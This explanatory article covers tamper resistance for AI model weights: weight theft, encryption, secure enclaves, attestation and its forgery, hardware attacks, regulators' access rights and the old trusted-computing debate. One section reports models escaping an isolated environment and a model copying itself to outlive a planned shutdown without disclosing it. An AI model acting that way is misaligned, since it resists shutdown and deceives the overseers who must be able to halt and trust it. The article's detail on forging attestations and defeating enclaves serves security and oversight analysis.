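# Tamper-Resistant AI Systems and the Problem of External Oversight and Shutdown

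## What tamper resistance protects, and whom it keeps out

Tamper resistance makes it hard for anyone without the right key to read, alter or bypass a system. Banks use it in payment cards and cash machines, and AI developers use it to guard their most valuable models against thieves and saboteurs. It can also shut out people with a good reason to get in, such as an auditor who needs to examine a model, a regulator who wants a fault in it corrected, or the company running it, which may have to stop it quickly. How much security conflicts with outside oversight depends on what each protection does and who holds the keys.

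### Weights, and why people steal them

Most of a modern AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. They start out as more or less random values, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs are good enough to use. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. A single weight means little on its own, but together the weights hold most of what the developer paid for.

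A model costs a great deal to train and very little to run, which makes the file containing its weights worth stealing. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Generating a thousand tokens (fragments of words) with a finished model cost less than half a cent. A thief can use such a model without the data, research and computing power needed to rebuild it. The thief needs only enough computing power to run it and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of the calculation), which the structure of the weights may reveal.

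A stolen copy also runs without supervision. A developer can watch for abuse and close accounts when customers use a model through its own service, but not when the model runs on someone else's machine. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Security Priorities* that many safeguards are in the weights themselves, and that researchers have removed such safeguards with a small amount of further training while keeping the model's full abilities. Meta's language model leaked online in 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak there. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time permanently left its developer's control.

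The size of a model's weights used to offer some defence against theft, because terabytes of data are hard to send out of a data centre unnoticed. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief can weaken this defence by compressing the weights first.

Someone who can alter a model's weights, not just copy them, can do damage that is harder to notice. A saboteur might remove a safeguard, or train the model to show a behaviour only in response to a particular phrase, and the developer might then unknowingly serve the altered model to its customers. California's law requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", so a developer's own staff count as possible tamperers.

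### What encryption and signatures do

Security engineers usually divide their aims into confidentiality, integrity, and availability, which *Title 44* of the U.S. Code (2011) defines for federal agencies. Confidentiality means preserving restrictions on who may see information. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access. For an AI model, the three aims are to keep outsiders from reading the model, changing it, or stopping it from running.

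Encryption keeps a model's weights confidential by scrambling them with a key, a secret string of digits, which makes them look like noise to anyone without it. The key is tiny next to the weights, so guarding the weights becomes largely a matter of guarding the key. The key's holder can also destroy it. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *zeroization* as destroying a key so that nobody can recover any information about its value. This ends access to the model permanently if no other copy of the key and no unencrypted copy of the weights exists.

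Encryption doesn't protect a model's weights while they are in use, because in practice a machine has to decrypt them first. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) puts the slowdown at about a hundredfold even for leading methods. Secure enclaves, regions of a processor whose memory is sealed from the rest of the machine, protect the decrypted weights during use.

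A digital signature protects a file's integrity. The developer computes it from the file using a private key, which NIST defines as a key that belongs uniquely to its owner and stays secret. Checking the signature requires only the matching public key, which, as the IEEE's *Digital signatures* explains, is available to anyone. If even one number in the file changes, the check fails. According to one of the definitions in NIST's *digital signature*, signatures do not provide confidentiality. This helps oversight because an auditor who receives a signed but unencrypted file can read all of it and confirm that it is genuine.

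A signature alone does not prevent anyone from altering the file. To keep an altered model from running, the machine must load only files whose signatures pass the check. Many systems work this way, and a regulator who wants a fault corrected on one of them needs the developer's private key or cooperation.

Spare servers, backup copies and automatic restarts keep a model available through an attack or a power failure. They also make it harder for an official with a shutdown order to switch the model off, because there are several copies to find.

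### Resistance and evidence

No physical protection is perfect. Smith (2011) writes in the encyclopedia entry *Tamper Evidence* that marketing departments like the phrase "tamper-proof", while the engineers who build the devices consider it only an aspiration. Engineers instead refer to four techniques, which are tamper resistance, detection, response and evidence. Tamper evidence aims to ensure that interference leaves an irreversible physical change that a later audit can observe. The basic example is a security seal across a machine's lid, though Smith notes that such seals are often easy to defeat.

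Tamper response goes further by making the device react to interference, for instance by erasing its keys. The chip maker AMD's *Physical Security* summarises how FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware, arranges these techniques in levels. The second level requires tamper evidence. The third adds strong enclosures, and the device must immediately erase unprotected secrets when someone forces a cover or door. The fourth extends detection and response to the whole enclosure.

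The choice of technique matters to an overseer. A seal only shows that somebody has opened the machine, so an inspector can break it, do the work and fit a new one. A device that erases its keys when opened will erase them for an inspector with a court order as well as for a burglar. It is uncertain how well these techniques would work on advanced AI chips, since Reuel and colleagues found only limited evidence of practical success. Any enclosure would also need openings for cooling and for fast connections between chips.

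### A closed model in a rented data centre

Suppose a developer trains a closed model, meaning one whose weights it keeps secret, and licenses it to an insurance company to sort claims. The model runs on rented servers in a data centre that neither company owns. Such arrangements are common. Gekker and colleagues describe work by OpenAI with Microsoft, and by Anthropic with Amazon, to run models inside protected hardware in the cloud companies' data centres. This appeals to developers because they can use machines they do not own without handing the weights to the machines' owner.

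In the simplest version, the developer holds the keys that decrypt the weights and sign updates. The data-centre host controls the building, power and network, and the developer's protections work against the host as much as against a remote hacker. The insurer, as the deploying company, answers to its customers for the model's decisions but sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The user is a claimant, who may never learn which model handled the claim. An auditor examines the system on somebody's behalf, and a regulator has legal powers over one or more of the companies.

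The model itself is also a possible tamperer. OpenAI (2026) reported in July that models being tested had broken out of an isolated environment and into another company's servers. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved, so encryption can contain a model as well as protect it.

Developers now test for milder versions of this behaviour. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes three scenarios in which a model called Beam could resist shutdown and six in which it could weaken the monitoring of its actions, for example by disabling a log. Beam did neither in any of the nine. In a separate scenario, when Beam learned that it would be permanently shut down before it could finish its job, it began copying itself to an outside workspace so that a copy could complete the work, and it never disclosed this. Several other models got clean scores on that test,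 but in the transcripts the evaluators reviewed, these models had not noticed that the shutdown would cut their work short. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how they would behave if they did notice.

Results like these give overseers their own reason to want tamper resistance, because a log or an off-switch is of little use if the model can alter it.

### Inspecting, modifying, halting

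An overseer may need to inspect, modify, or halt a system. The various "kill switch" bills address halting, but European Union law covers all three.

Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it, including its source code. The Commission specified what this access can involve in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission's evaluators may ask for the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with it. The developer must keep this access free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation".

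The Commission has to go through the developer for lasting changes. Under Article 93, it can request that the developer take measures to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the July regulation also permits an interim order that keeps a model off the market before formal proceedings open.

According to *Recital 115* of the same Act, developers of models with systemic risks should also guard against leaks, theft and unauthorised access, for instance by securing the weights and the servers. To meet both duties, a developer needs a system that keeps thieves out but still gives the Commission's experts access by a set date.

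In the insurance example, the parties' needs look roughly like this:

| Party | Inspect | Modify | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, to find faults | Yes, to repair or update | Yes |
| Data-centre host | After a break-in on its machines | No | In an emergency |
| Deploying company (insurer) | To explain a decision | To correct errors in its own use | Yes |
| User (claimant) | Indirectly, through a complaint or an auditor | No | No, though a claimant may ask for a human decision |
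| Auditor | Yes | Temporarily, for tests | No, but may recommend it |
| Regulator | Yes | By requiring the developer to act | By order |
| The model | No need that others must meet | Possible tamperer | May resist or evade |

Suppose the model starts rejecting valid claims from one town. The insurer can see the pattern but cannot find the cause in the outputs. The auditor wants to inspect the weights and the model's internal activity, but the host cannot help because the protection stops it from reading its own machines' memory. Gekker and colleagues list barriers that prevent organisations from adopting protected hardware, and one is uncertainty about how to respond to an incident without looking inside the enclave. Defenders therefore face this problem as well as outside overseers.

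Legal restrictions can block some overseers before they reach any encryption. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites privacy law, trade secrets and export controls, the last of which may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information. California's law allows developers to redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. They must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns permit, describe and justify what they removed.

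A company that dislikes scrutiny could overuse such reasons. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do. Gekker and colleagues, three of whom work for a firm that sells AI security audits, also argue that proprietary concerns should not become a veto, and suggest using vetted assessors and tiered disclosure.

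### The argument that protection weakens oversight

The case for a conflict between security and oversight runs as follows:

1. A protection works against everyone without the key, whatever their motive.
2. Overseers usually lack the key.
3. Oversight requires reading, altering or stopping the system.
4. So stronger protection means weaker oversight.

The first premise is close to a description of encryption, since whether someone can decrypt data depends only on whether they have the key. Critics of trusted computing, an earlier plan to seal parts of personal computers even against their owners, raised a similar objection. Reuel and colleagues accept a cautious version of the conclusion when they write that broad access to some AI systems may conflict with keeping them secure.

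Each premise is open to doubt, however. The first is doubtful because designers can make access selective, so that an auditor can run agreed tests on the weights without being able to copy them. The second is doubtful because who holds the keys is a choice. Gekker and colleagues observe that key management in enclave-based systems defaults to the hardware vendor, and Reuel and colleagues discuss ways to divide control so that a model runs only when several parties agree. The third is doubtful because stopping a system takes less access than reading it, since the host can cut the power to a server without decrypting the weights.

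## Encrypted weights and secure enclaves

A secure enclave protects a model's weights while a processor is using them, even on a machine that belongs to somebody else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how this can work in a rented data centre. The developer releases the key to the weights only to an enclave that can prove which software it is running. (Pattern Labs, a security company, has since renamed itself Irregular.)

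The design assumes that the developer, the host and the insurer do not trust one another. The developer wants to keep the weights from the host and the insurer, and the insurer wants to keep its customers' claims from the developer and the host. The host wants to be able to promise both that it cannot see the weights or the claims. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore assume an attacker who controls everything outside the enclave, including the server's operating system, storage and network.

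### From encrypted file to running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give a general design, and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* documents the procedure for that company's own chips. In the insurance example, the two together come to roughly this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores the encrypted file at the data centre. It keeps the key on a key server, along with a list of the software that may receive it.
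2. The host starts an enclave on one of its servers and loads a program that can run models.
3. The hardware measures the program by computing a short fingerprint of it.
4. A verifier, working with the key server, sends the enclave a random number. The enclave answers with an attestation, a report that contains the measurement and the random number and carries the hardware's signature.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the developer's list.
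6. If they match, the key server encrypts the key so that only this enclave can open it, and sends it over.
7. The enclave decrypts the weights inside its sealed memory and begins to answer the insurer's requests.

The measurement in step 3 is a hash, a string of digits calculated from a file's entire contents. Anjuna, which sells software for enclaves, points out that changing a single bit of the code changes the measurement completely. The new hash doesn't reveal whether the change was large or small, harmless or malicious.

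The random number prevents an attacker from recording an uncompromised machine's attestation and sending it again later from a compromised one. Step 6 also needs a precaution, because messages between the enclave and the key server pass through the host. The enclave creates a new key pair and includes the public key in its attestation. The key server encrypts its reply with that key, so the host can copy the reply but cannot read it.

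Besides checking the program, the verifier rejects unexpected firmware (the low-level software that controls a device), disabled security features and revoked certificates, according to NVIDIA. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, documents a similar control in its key service, where a customer can write a rule that permits decryption only if the measurements in a signed attestation match those in the rule.

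Large models do most of their calculation on GPUs, processors that perform many operations in parallel. A GPU is a separate device from the main processor, so the weights must travel between the two. Some GPUs now have their own enclaves. These GPUs receive the weights encrypted, decrypt them in their own memory and switch off their debugging features and performance counters while they work. Engineers can also attach an ordinary GPU to the main processor's enclave, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the data then travels unencrypted between the two devices and that this approach "is not airtight".

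NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists three generations of GPU with built-in protection and advertises near-native speed, even for a whole rack of its newest chips. That is a vendor's figure, but even a much slower enclave would be faster than computing on encrypted data, which slows the work a hundredfold. According to Intel's documentation, a GPU's enclave relies on the main processor's enclave to establish trust in the GPU and manage the channel between them. An attacker who breaks the main processor's enclave may therefore be able to compromise the GPU's as well.

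### Where the key server sits

The host's own key service is the most convenient option for the developer but the least secure. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account, edits one policy to grant themselves access, and decrypts the weights without using an enclave. The host also has physical and network access to the service.

A developer can keep the host out of key management by running the key server on its own premises. It must then build the server securely and check attestations correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic regard as a hard engineering task. Alternatively, the key server can run inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves protected hardware. The top two of RAND's five security levels, which are for models that states might try to steal, effectively require this.

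At those levels a developer may want to go further and seal the weights from the beginning of training, so that its own staff never have direct access. This would prevent employees from stealing the weights, but it would also prevent the company's researchers from examining the internals of a model that has started to behave oddly, unless the company had approved their tools in advance. The developer would have to plan for its own inspections much as an outsider does.

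Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to log every use of the key server and, for risky models, to keep the server offline until someone needs it. The advice is meant to catch thieves, but a regulator could also use the log to see when and where the model had started up, if the developer handed it over.

### What an outsider can check

The program inside the enclave, which fetches the weights, decrypts them and runs the model, does not need to be secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that it must not contain any of the developer's secrets, because somebody could extract them from the file. They recommend that every party be able to audit the source code. The developer would check whether the program could leak weights, and the insurer would check whether it could leak claims.

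The finished program might differ from the source code the insurer has read. If only the developer compiles it, the insurer has to trust that the developer added nothing. With a reproducible build, each party compiles the same source separately and gets a bit-for-bit identical file, so the measurement in the attestation can be traced back to code that everyone has read.

NVIDIA expects most customers to forgo unrestricted review of one another's code. In its *Trust & Threat Model*, the parties instead agree on signed files, permitted network connections, logging rules and the conditions for releasing the key. Source review and outside audits may still be necessary for sensitive deployments. An insurance regulator would have good reason to insist on them, because an attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. NVIDIA lists a malicious program supplied by the model's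 developer among the threats its protections do not stop.

An overseer could easily miss that the program's measurement doesn't show which model it has loaded. The program is a general-purpose loader, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the same one may serve many models. A developer could replace the weights with a newer version without changing the measurement. A regulator who wants to know which model turned down a claim in March also needs a hash of the weights and a rule that ties that hash to the key.

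### An auditor adds a recording tool

In the example of the model that rejects valid claims from one town, the auditor wants to record the model's internal activity, the intermediate numbers it calculates between reading a claim and deciding on it. Those numbers exist only inside the sealed memory, so the auditor writes a small tool to copy them out, and the host adds the tool to the loader and restarts the server.

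The hardware now computes a different measurement. The verifier does not find it on the developer's list, so the key server does not release the key and the weights stay encrypted. The insurer cannot use the model until the host restores the old program. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes this outcome among its checks for a correct installation. Starting an unapproved build should result in a denial that cites the changed measurement.

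Attaching the tool to a running enclave would not work either, because the hardware disables debugging there. NVIDIA's tests also check that remote logins, consoles and memory dumps from the host fail. Some enclaves have a debug mode, but it would not help the auditor. AWS explains that an enclave started in debug mode on its system reports measurements made up entirely of zeros, and no sensible key policy would accept those. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that if an enclave could decrypt the weights in debug mode, an attacker could probably decrypt them outside the enclave too.

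The system is working as designed. A thief who wanted the weights would add much the same tool, and in either case the key server receives only a hash that is not on its list. The recordings are also sensitive because they would contain traces of claimants' data, and enough of them might help someone reconstruct parts of the model.

For the tool to run, several people would have to agree to several things:

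| What needs approval | Who approves it | What they would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's source code | Developer and insurer | Whether it could leak weights or claimants' data |
| The finished program | Everyone who relies on it | Whether it matches the source code |
| The new measurement | Developer, through the key policy | Whether this program may receive the key |
| A way out for the recordings | Developer and insurer | Who receives them, and for how long |
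| Removal after the audit | Developer | Whether the old measurement still unlocks the weights |

Most of this resembles an ordinary software update. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* prescribes the same treatment for a new version of the inference server, the program that runs the model. The operator captures the new measurements, someone approves the policy change, and the old values stay on file in case the update has to be reversed. The last row of the table matters because an intruder could start up a retired enclave with a known flaw and use it to obtain the key, an attack that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. An audit build left on the approved list for years would give an intruder a similar opportunity.

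The engineering is manageable, but the developer can refuse the step in the third row, and an order to the host or the insurer can't get around that refusal. A regulator therefore needs either legal power over the developer or an agreement made before the model goes into service. The agreement is easier, since the developer could put an audit build on the approved list from the first day. Later sections discuss audits that run inside enclaves. The model's internal activity during last month's rejections is gone, so the auditor will have to run those claims again, which is possible only if somebody kept them.

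### When the operator cannot see the users' data

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat keeping the weights secret and keeping users' data secret as independent aims, and a system can pursue one without the other. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service designed to keep users' data secret, which Apple introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. The service hides users' requests from Apple, even though Apple originally ran it on its own servers in its own data centres.

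A user's phone first checks the attestations of several servers, then encrypts the request so that only those servers can decrypt it. Equipment in between, such as load balancers, cannot read it. The server deletes the user's data after answering. It also generates new encryption keys for its storage at every restart and keeps no copy of the old ones, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

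Apple deliberately built the servers without the remote login, interactive debugger and general-purpose logging that administrators normally depend on. Even in an emergency, staff receive only a limited set of measurements and log entries, whose form Apple has fixed and reviewed beforehand. They cannot read a request while the server is handling it or afterwards. They would also struggle to pick out one person's traffic, because a relay run by another company hides the address of the user's device.

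The design considerably improves privacy but weakens oversight. A developer that can read its traffic can search last week's conversations for signs of fraud or a misbehaving model, but the operator of a service like Apple's has no such archive. Any check for harmful use would have to run on the server as part of the approved software, at the time of the request, and report no more than the fixed log entries allow.

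In return, outsiders get a much better view of the software. Apple promised to release the software images and to publish the measurement of every program that runs on the service in a public log that nobody can edit without detection. Users' devices send data only to servers whose attested measurements appear in the log. If Apple added a hidden recorder, by choice or under government order, it would have to list the altered software publicly, or users' devices would not send data to the servers running it. Researchers can run a lightly modified copy of the software on a Mac, and Apple pays for important flaws they find.

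The software images Apple publishes contain compiled programs, and Apple committed to publishing only a subset of the security-critical source code, so researchers have to work backwards from machine code for the rest. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days between logging a release and publishing its image, unless an update comes sooner, so a version can serve users for weeks before anyone outside Apple can study it. *PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, repeated the cryptographer Matthew Green's concern that it was unclear how much of the machine-learning code Apple would release for audit.

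If all the software were published, an overseer could see what could happen to a user's data, but not whether the model gives worse answers to some people than to others. That depends on the weights and on what people ask, so an auditor would have to send test requests or persuade users to share their records.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in 2026 that the service would also run in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. This brings it closer to the insurance example, since one company's software runs on another company's machines. Apple still decides which software the phones will trust, and it keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the service. Apple also says it does not rely on enclaves alone. For components that could expose user data if compromised, attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple planned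 to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

For business customers, NVIDIA's *Introduction* proposes hiding both the weights and the data. The developer delivers an encrypted model to an environment the customer controls, keeps sole control of the weights, and never sees the inputs or outputs. An insurer with this arrangement could misuse the model without the developer noticing. But NVIDIA lets the customer decide what the system logs and how long to keep the records, so the insurer could store every claim and decision and give them to a regulator on request. Under Apple's system, only users could keep such records. Rules on record retention may matter more to an overseer than the enclave, and regulators can write them without knowing cryptography.

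### The secure weight module

An enclave on an ordinary processor still depends on many other components. Gekker and colleagues count dozens in even the most advanced deployments, and an attacker who broke any one of them could expose the weights. They propose replacing these components with a secure weight module, a dedicated device that would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside a single tamper-resistant enclosure.

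The module would accept an input, run the model and return an output, and perhaps perform a few other functions. It would have no operating system, no drivers and no general-purpose instructions that an attacker could use to copy data. The weights would be stored in write-once memory, connected by fixed pathways to a separate area for inputs, intermediate values and outputs. An independent monitor would raise a fault if the chip behaved irregularly. A device this simple might allow formal verification, a mathematical proof that the design has certain security properties, which is impractical for a commercial processor with billions of transistors.

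The module would be harder for an auditor to inspect than an enclave, which can run the recording tool as soon as the developer adds a measurement to a list. The module has nowhere to run the tool, so unless its designers included a function for reading internal activity, nobody can read it, not even the developer. Gekker and colleagues leave room for such functions and suggest signed error reports and restricted diagnostics that reveal nothing about the weights. But each extra function gives an attacker more to exploit, so a designer under pressure to keep the interface small will want to leave the auditor's function out. Overseers who want it need to ask while the specification is still open. Corrections could also become slower, since nobody could edit the weights in place.

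The module might also limit ordinary outside testing. A competitor can train a copy of a model on its outputs without access to the weights, and Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem that the module would not solve by itself. The defences they suggest include returning only the most likely tokens instead of full probabilities, withholding the model's written reasoning, adding noise to the answers, and watching for suspicious patterns of queries. An auditor who submits thousands of nearly identical claims, changing only the claimant's town, would produce such a pattern.

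Gekker and colleagues estimate that the complete module is several years from production, and cite leading firms' estimates that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years. Existing devices that guard cryptographic keys contain fairly simple chips, but the module would need what is effectively a full GPU inside the enclosure. For now, the insurer's model would run in an enclave.

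### Attacks on enclaves

NVIDIA excludes physical attacks on the machine from what its protections cover, along with side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers a secret from indirect signs such as timing or patterns of memory use. Both exclusions became more worrying in autumn 2025, when researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. In each, someone with access to a server fits a small device between the processor and its memory.

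*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks to a common weakness. Server enclaves encrypt their memory, but writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can eventually use these repetitions to work out a secret. Intel's older enclaves for consumer machines varied the encryption at every write and resisted such attacks. Fixing the weakness requires changing the processor's encryption circuits, so a software update will not fix servers already in use.

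The newest of the three attacks, TEE.fail, works against current server memory. The researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), said they had extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines in good standing. They also used the keys against NVIDIA's GPU protection, which let them run AI workloads without an enclave. According to SecurityWeek, this worked because NVIDIA's scheme anchors its trust in the main processor's enclave, the dependence that Intel's documentation describes. The Hacker News reported no known criminal use of the attack at the time.

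Neither processor maker regards this as a fault in its product. Intel maintained in its *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD announced in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation, for the same reason. The position is coherent, but it does not match what some buyers expect. For its two highest security levels, RAND calls for enclaves that include protection against physical attack, and current server enclaves do not meet that condition by themselves. A separate RAND guide, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, repeats a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which the 2025 attacks contradict.

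*TEE Anchor* observes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack this way, because somebody has to install the device. Guards help against outside intruders. In the insurance example, however, the host employs the guards, and the host is one of the parties that the enclave is supposed to keep out. A developer that relies on the host's locks and staff rules is again trusting the host to some extent, which the enclave was meant to make unnecessary.

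Locks do not protect against software flaws. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which one generation of AMD server chips derives its attestation keys. Google Cloud disclosed a vulnerability in the firmware of Intel's enclaves in February 2026 and another in AMD's in April, which it has reported as fixed. Vendors can usually patch such flaws, but a signing key that leaked before the patch remains a problem afterwards.

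Everyone involved also has to trust the chip maker, because the proof that an enclave is genuine rests on a key that the manufacturer created or certified. When Intel's attestation service checks a GPU, it can pass the evidence to NVIDIA's own service for verification. Outsiders have limited means of checking NVIDIA's work. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieced together how the protection works from scattered documents and experiments, because no public specifications existed. A manufacturer that made a mistake, or acted under secret orders from its government, could undermine every attestation from its chips. Apple's use of two independent vendors reduces this risk but makes the system more complicated.

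### If attestations can be forged

Anyone who extracts a machine's attestation key can sign any report, and the signature will pass every check because the key is genuine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recounts how the WireTap researchers demonstrated this on working software. They obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of hardware. They then used a forged attestation to join the test version of a blockchain network and received the secret that its enclaves were supposed to protect. A developer's key server would likewise release the key to the weights if it received a forged attestation signed with a genuine key.

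An extracted key can let someone steal the model from its developer, and it can also give an overseer false assurance. Suppose a regulator lets an insurer use only an audited version of a model, and checks an attestation every month to confirm that this version is running. Someone with the key could run other software on the server and keep sending attestations that pass the check. If the regulator had cut back its inspections because of the attestations, it would be worse off than without them.

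The likelihood of this depends on who has both a motive and access to the machine. A commercial data-centre host can reach the hardware but gains little from changing how an insurer handles claims. An insurer that runs the model on its own premises, as NVIDIA's design permits, has access and possibly a motive. The worst case is an agreement between governments. Gekker and colleagues suggest that secure weight modules could help states verify one another's commitments about AI, but the party under inspection would own the building and have the resources of a state.

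Overseers can still use attestations if they consider who could have had physical access to the machine. The WireTap paper recommends that networks require separate permission to join, rather than admitting any machine with a valid report. A regulator could likewise accept reports only from servers listed in a registry like Apple's hardware ledger, and occasionally inspect those servers for added devices or broken seals. It could also submit test claims and compare the answers with those from a reference copy that the auditor has examined. If a key is stolen, the chip maker can revoke its certificate so that properly configured verifiers reject its reports, but someone must first discover the theft.

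## Trusted computing and copy protection: security against the owner

Most of the ideas behind today's enclaves come from trusted computing, a plan that computer companies proposed about twenty-five years ago for ordinary personal computers. Critics objected that it would protect the machine against the person who had bought it, and its defenders denied this. Much of the dispute was about whether owners should be able to make their computers send a false attestation. The same question arises for an insurer or a data-centre host whose software a regulator wants to check.

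### A security chip for every PC

In 1999 a group of computer companies formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), which specified a small chip for PC motherboards called a trusted platform module (TPM). The chip generates cryptographic keys and never releases the private ones unencrypted, so a virus cannot copy them. It also stores hashes of the software that loads when the machine starts. Anderson noted in *‘Trusted Computing’ Frequently Asked Questions* (2003) that IBM laptops with such a chip had been on sale since May 2002. In 2003 a successor, the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), whose members included AMD, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft, took over the specifications.

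Microsoft planned to build much more on this kind of hardware, in a project code-named Palladium and later renamed the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB). The project began around 1998, when a few employees working on copy protection for online films decided that their design had wider uses, according to a July 2002 interview with its manager, John Manferdelli (Microsoft, 2002).

Microsoft's technical FAQ, published a year later (Microsoft, 2003), lists four features. The processor would isolate a program's memory even from the operating system. A protected path would carry keystrokes to the program and its output to the screen. Sealed storage would encrypt data so that only a chosen program could open it. PCs could also send attestations.

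The stated purpose was to protect users from malicious software. *An Overview of Palladium*, a talk at MIT by the Microsoft architect LaMacchia, gives examples such as a virus that trades a random stock or posts someone's tax records to a newsgroup. Game consoles and set-top boxes avoid such attacks by refusing to run unknown software. *A Trusted Open Platform*, a technical account of NGSCB, describes a PC that still runs anything but lets a program keep secrets from everything else on the machine.

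Microsoft's claims became more modest as the debate went on. In 2002 Manferdelli said Palladium would greatly reduce the risk from many viruses. In its 2003 FAQ, Microsoft conceded that Palladium would not stop viruses by itself, because everything in ordinary Windows, including viruses, would run as before.

### Security for whom?

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, thought the plan would mainly benefit software vendors and the entertainment industry. An application would take its rules from a server that its vendor controlled. The chip would release the keys to the application's files only while the PC was running approved software. Owners could switch the chip off but would then lose access to the protected files. In Anderson's view, this transferred ultimate control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software.

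Anderson expected vendors to use that control to keep customers from leaving. A law firm that wanted to leave Microsoft Office in 2003 had to install other software, retrain its staff and convert its files. Once a thousand clients had sent the firm protected documents, it would also need a signed certificate from each client, and Microsoft could raise its prices accordingly. European law allowed companies to try to reverse-engineer a competitor's product to build a compatible one, but Anderson pointed out that nobody would succeed without the keys.

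Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called the plan "treacherous computing". In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, he compared it with GPG, a free encryption program. Someone who decrypts a message with GPG gets ordinary text that they can copy, forward or keep. A trusted computing application could show the same words on the screen but prevent the reader from doing anything else with them. Stallman granted that the plan's supporters were often right about its benefits but thought these were minor compared with the loss of control.

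Both critics saw that investigators would lose access along with owners. Stallman imagined a boss emailing staff an order to shred audit documents, in a message that no reporter's computer could open. Anderson noted that a company could make all its internal email expire after six months, and said this would have been useful to Arthur Andersen, the auditors in the Enron scandal. Microsoft acknowledged part of the problem in its FAQ, which suggests that police might have to break the chip in a seized machine because the company planned no mandatory key escrow. Microsoft also promised to fight any demand for a back door.

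The infrastructure could also have let someone shut down other people's machines. Anderson told a TCG symposium in Berlin that an American president might one day have a button that turned off every PC in China. He admitted that this was a slight exaggeration.

### The defenders' replies

*Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford, 2002) answered an earlier version of Anderson's FAQ. David Safford worked at IBM Research and had tested the chip on Windows and Linux. Anderson had written that the chip takes control when a PC starts and executes the first software itself. Safford replied that the chip executes nothing and only responds to requests. He also found no list of approved hardware or banned serial numbers in the specifications. Anderson's 2003 version describes the chip as a passive monitor, which suggests Safford was right on that point, but still attributes the lists to the wider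 system.

Safford also argued that the chip was poorly suited to copy protection because it was not secured against its owner. Its designers had left physical tamper resistance out of its security goals, and on IBM's version an owner could unplug the small board that held the chip. Safford personally thought copy protection "stupid", but he compared blaming the chip for it to banning encryption because terrorists might use it.

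This was a good defence of the hardware of 2002. However, Anderson had predicted that the chip's functions would move into the main processor, where they would be harder to attack. The server enclaves that now protect AI models are in the processor, and their makers advertise them as a way to keep out the machine's owner, so nobody can argue that they were never meant to do that.

Microsoft's main reply, in its NGSCB FAQ, was that users would stay in control because they would decide whether to switch the features on and which protected programs to run. Nobody would need Microsoft's approval to write such a program, and the company denied that NGSCB could find and delete unlicensed software. Yet the same FAQ explains that copy protection systems enforce rules that a user has accepted even if the machine's owner later tries to subvert them, and that NGSCB would help such systems. These statements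 are consistent only if control means deciding whether to accept a rule, whereas the critics wanted owners to be able to change their minds afterwards.

In *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), an anonymous blogger defended the scheme as voluntary. The blogger argued that companies would offer films and services they would otherwise have withheld for fear of copying, so the scheme should be compared with a world that had fewer services. If the terms were bad, customers would go elsewhere. This argument is persuasive for a film that somebody can do without, but less so for a bank account or the file format that all one's clients use.

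The features could also have helped the entertainment industry's opponents. *Microsoft Security Plan Has Gaps, Study Says* (Fisher, 2003) describes an argument by Harvard researchers that pirates could use attestation to protect their own file-sharing. This argument supports Safford's view that the hardware is a neutral tool, though such uses do little to help an owner against a company with market power.

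### Owner override

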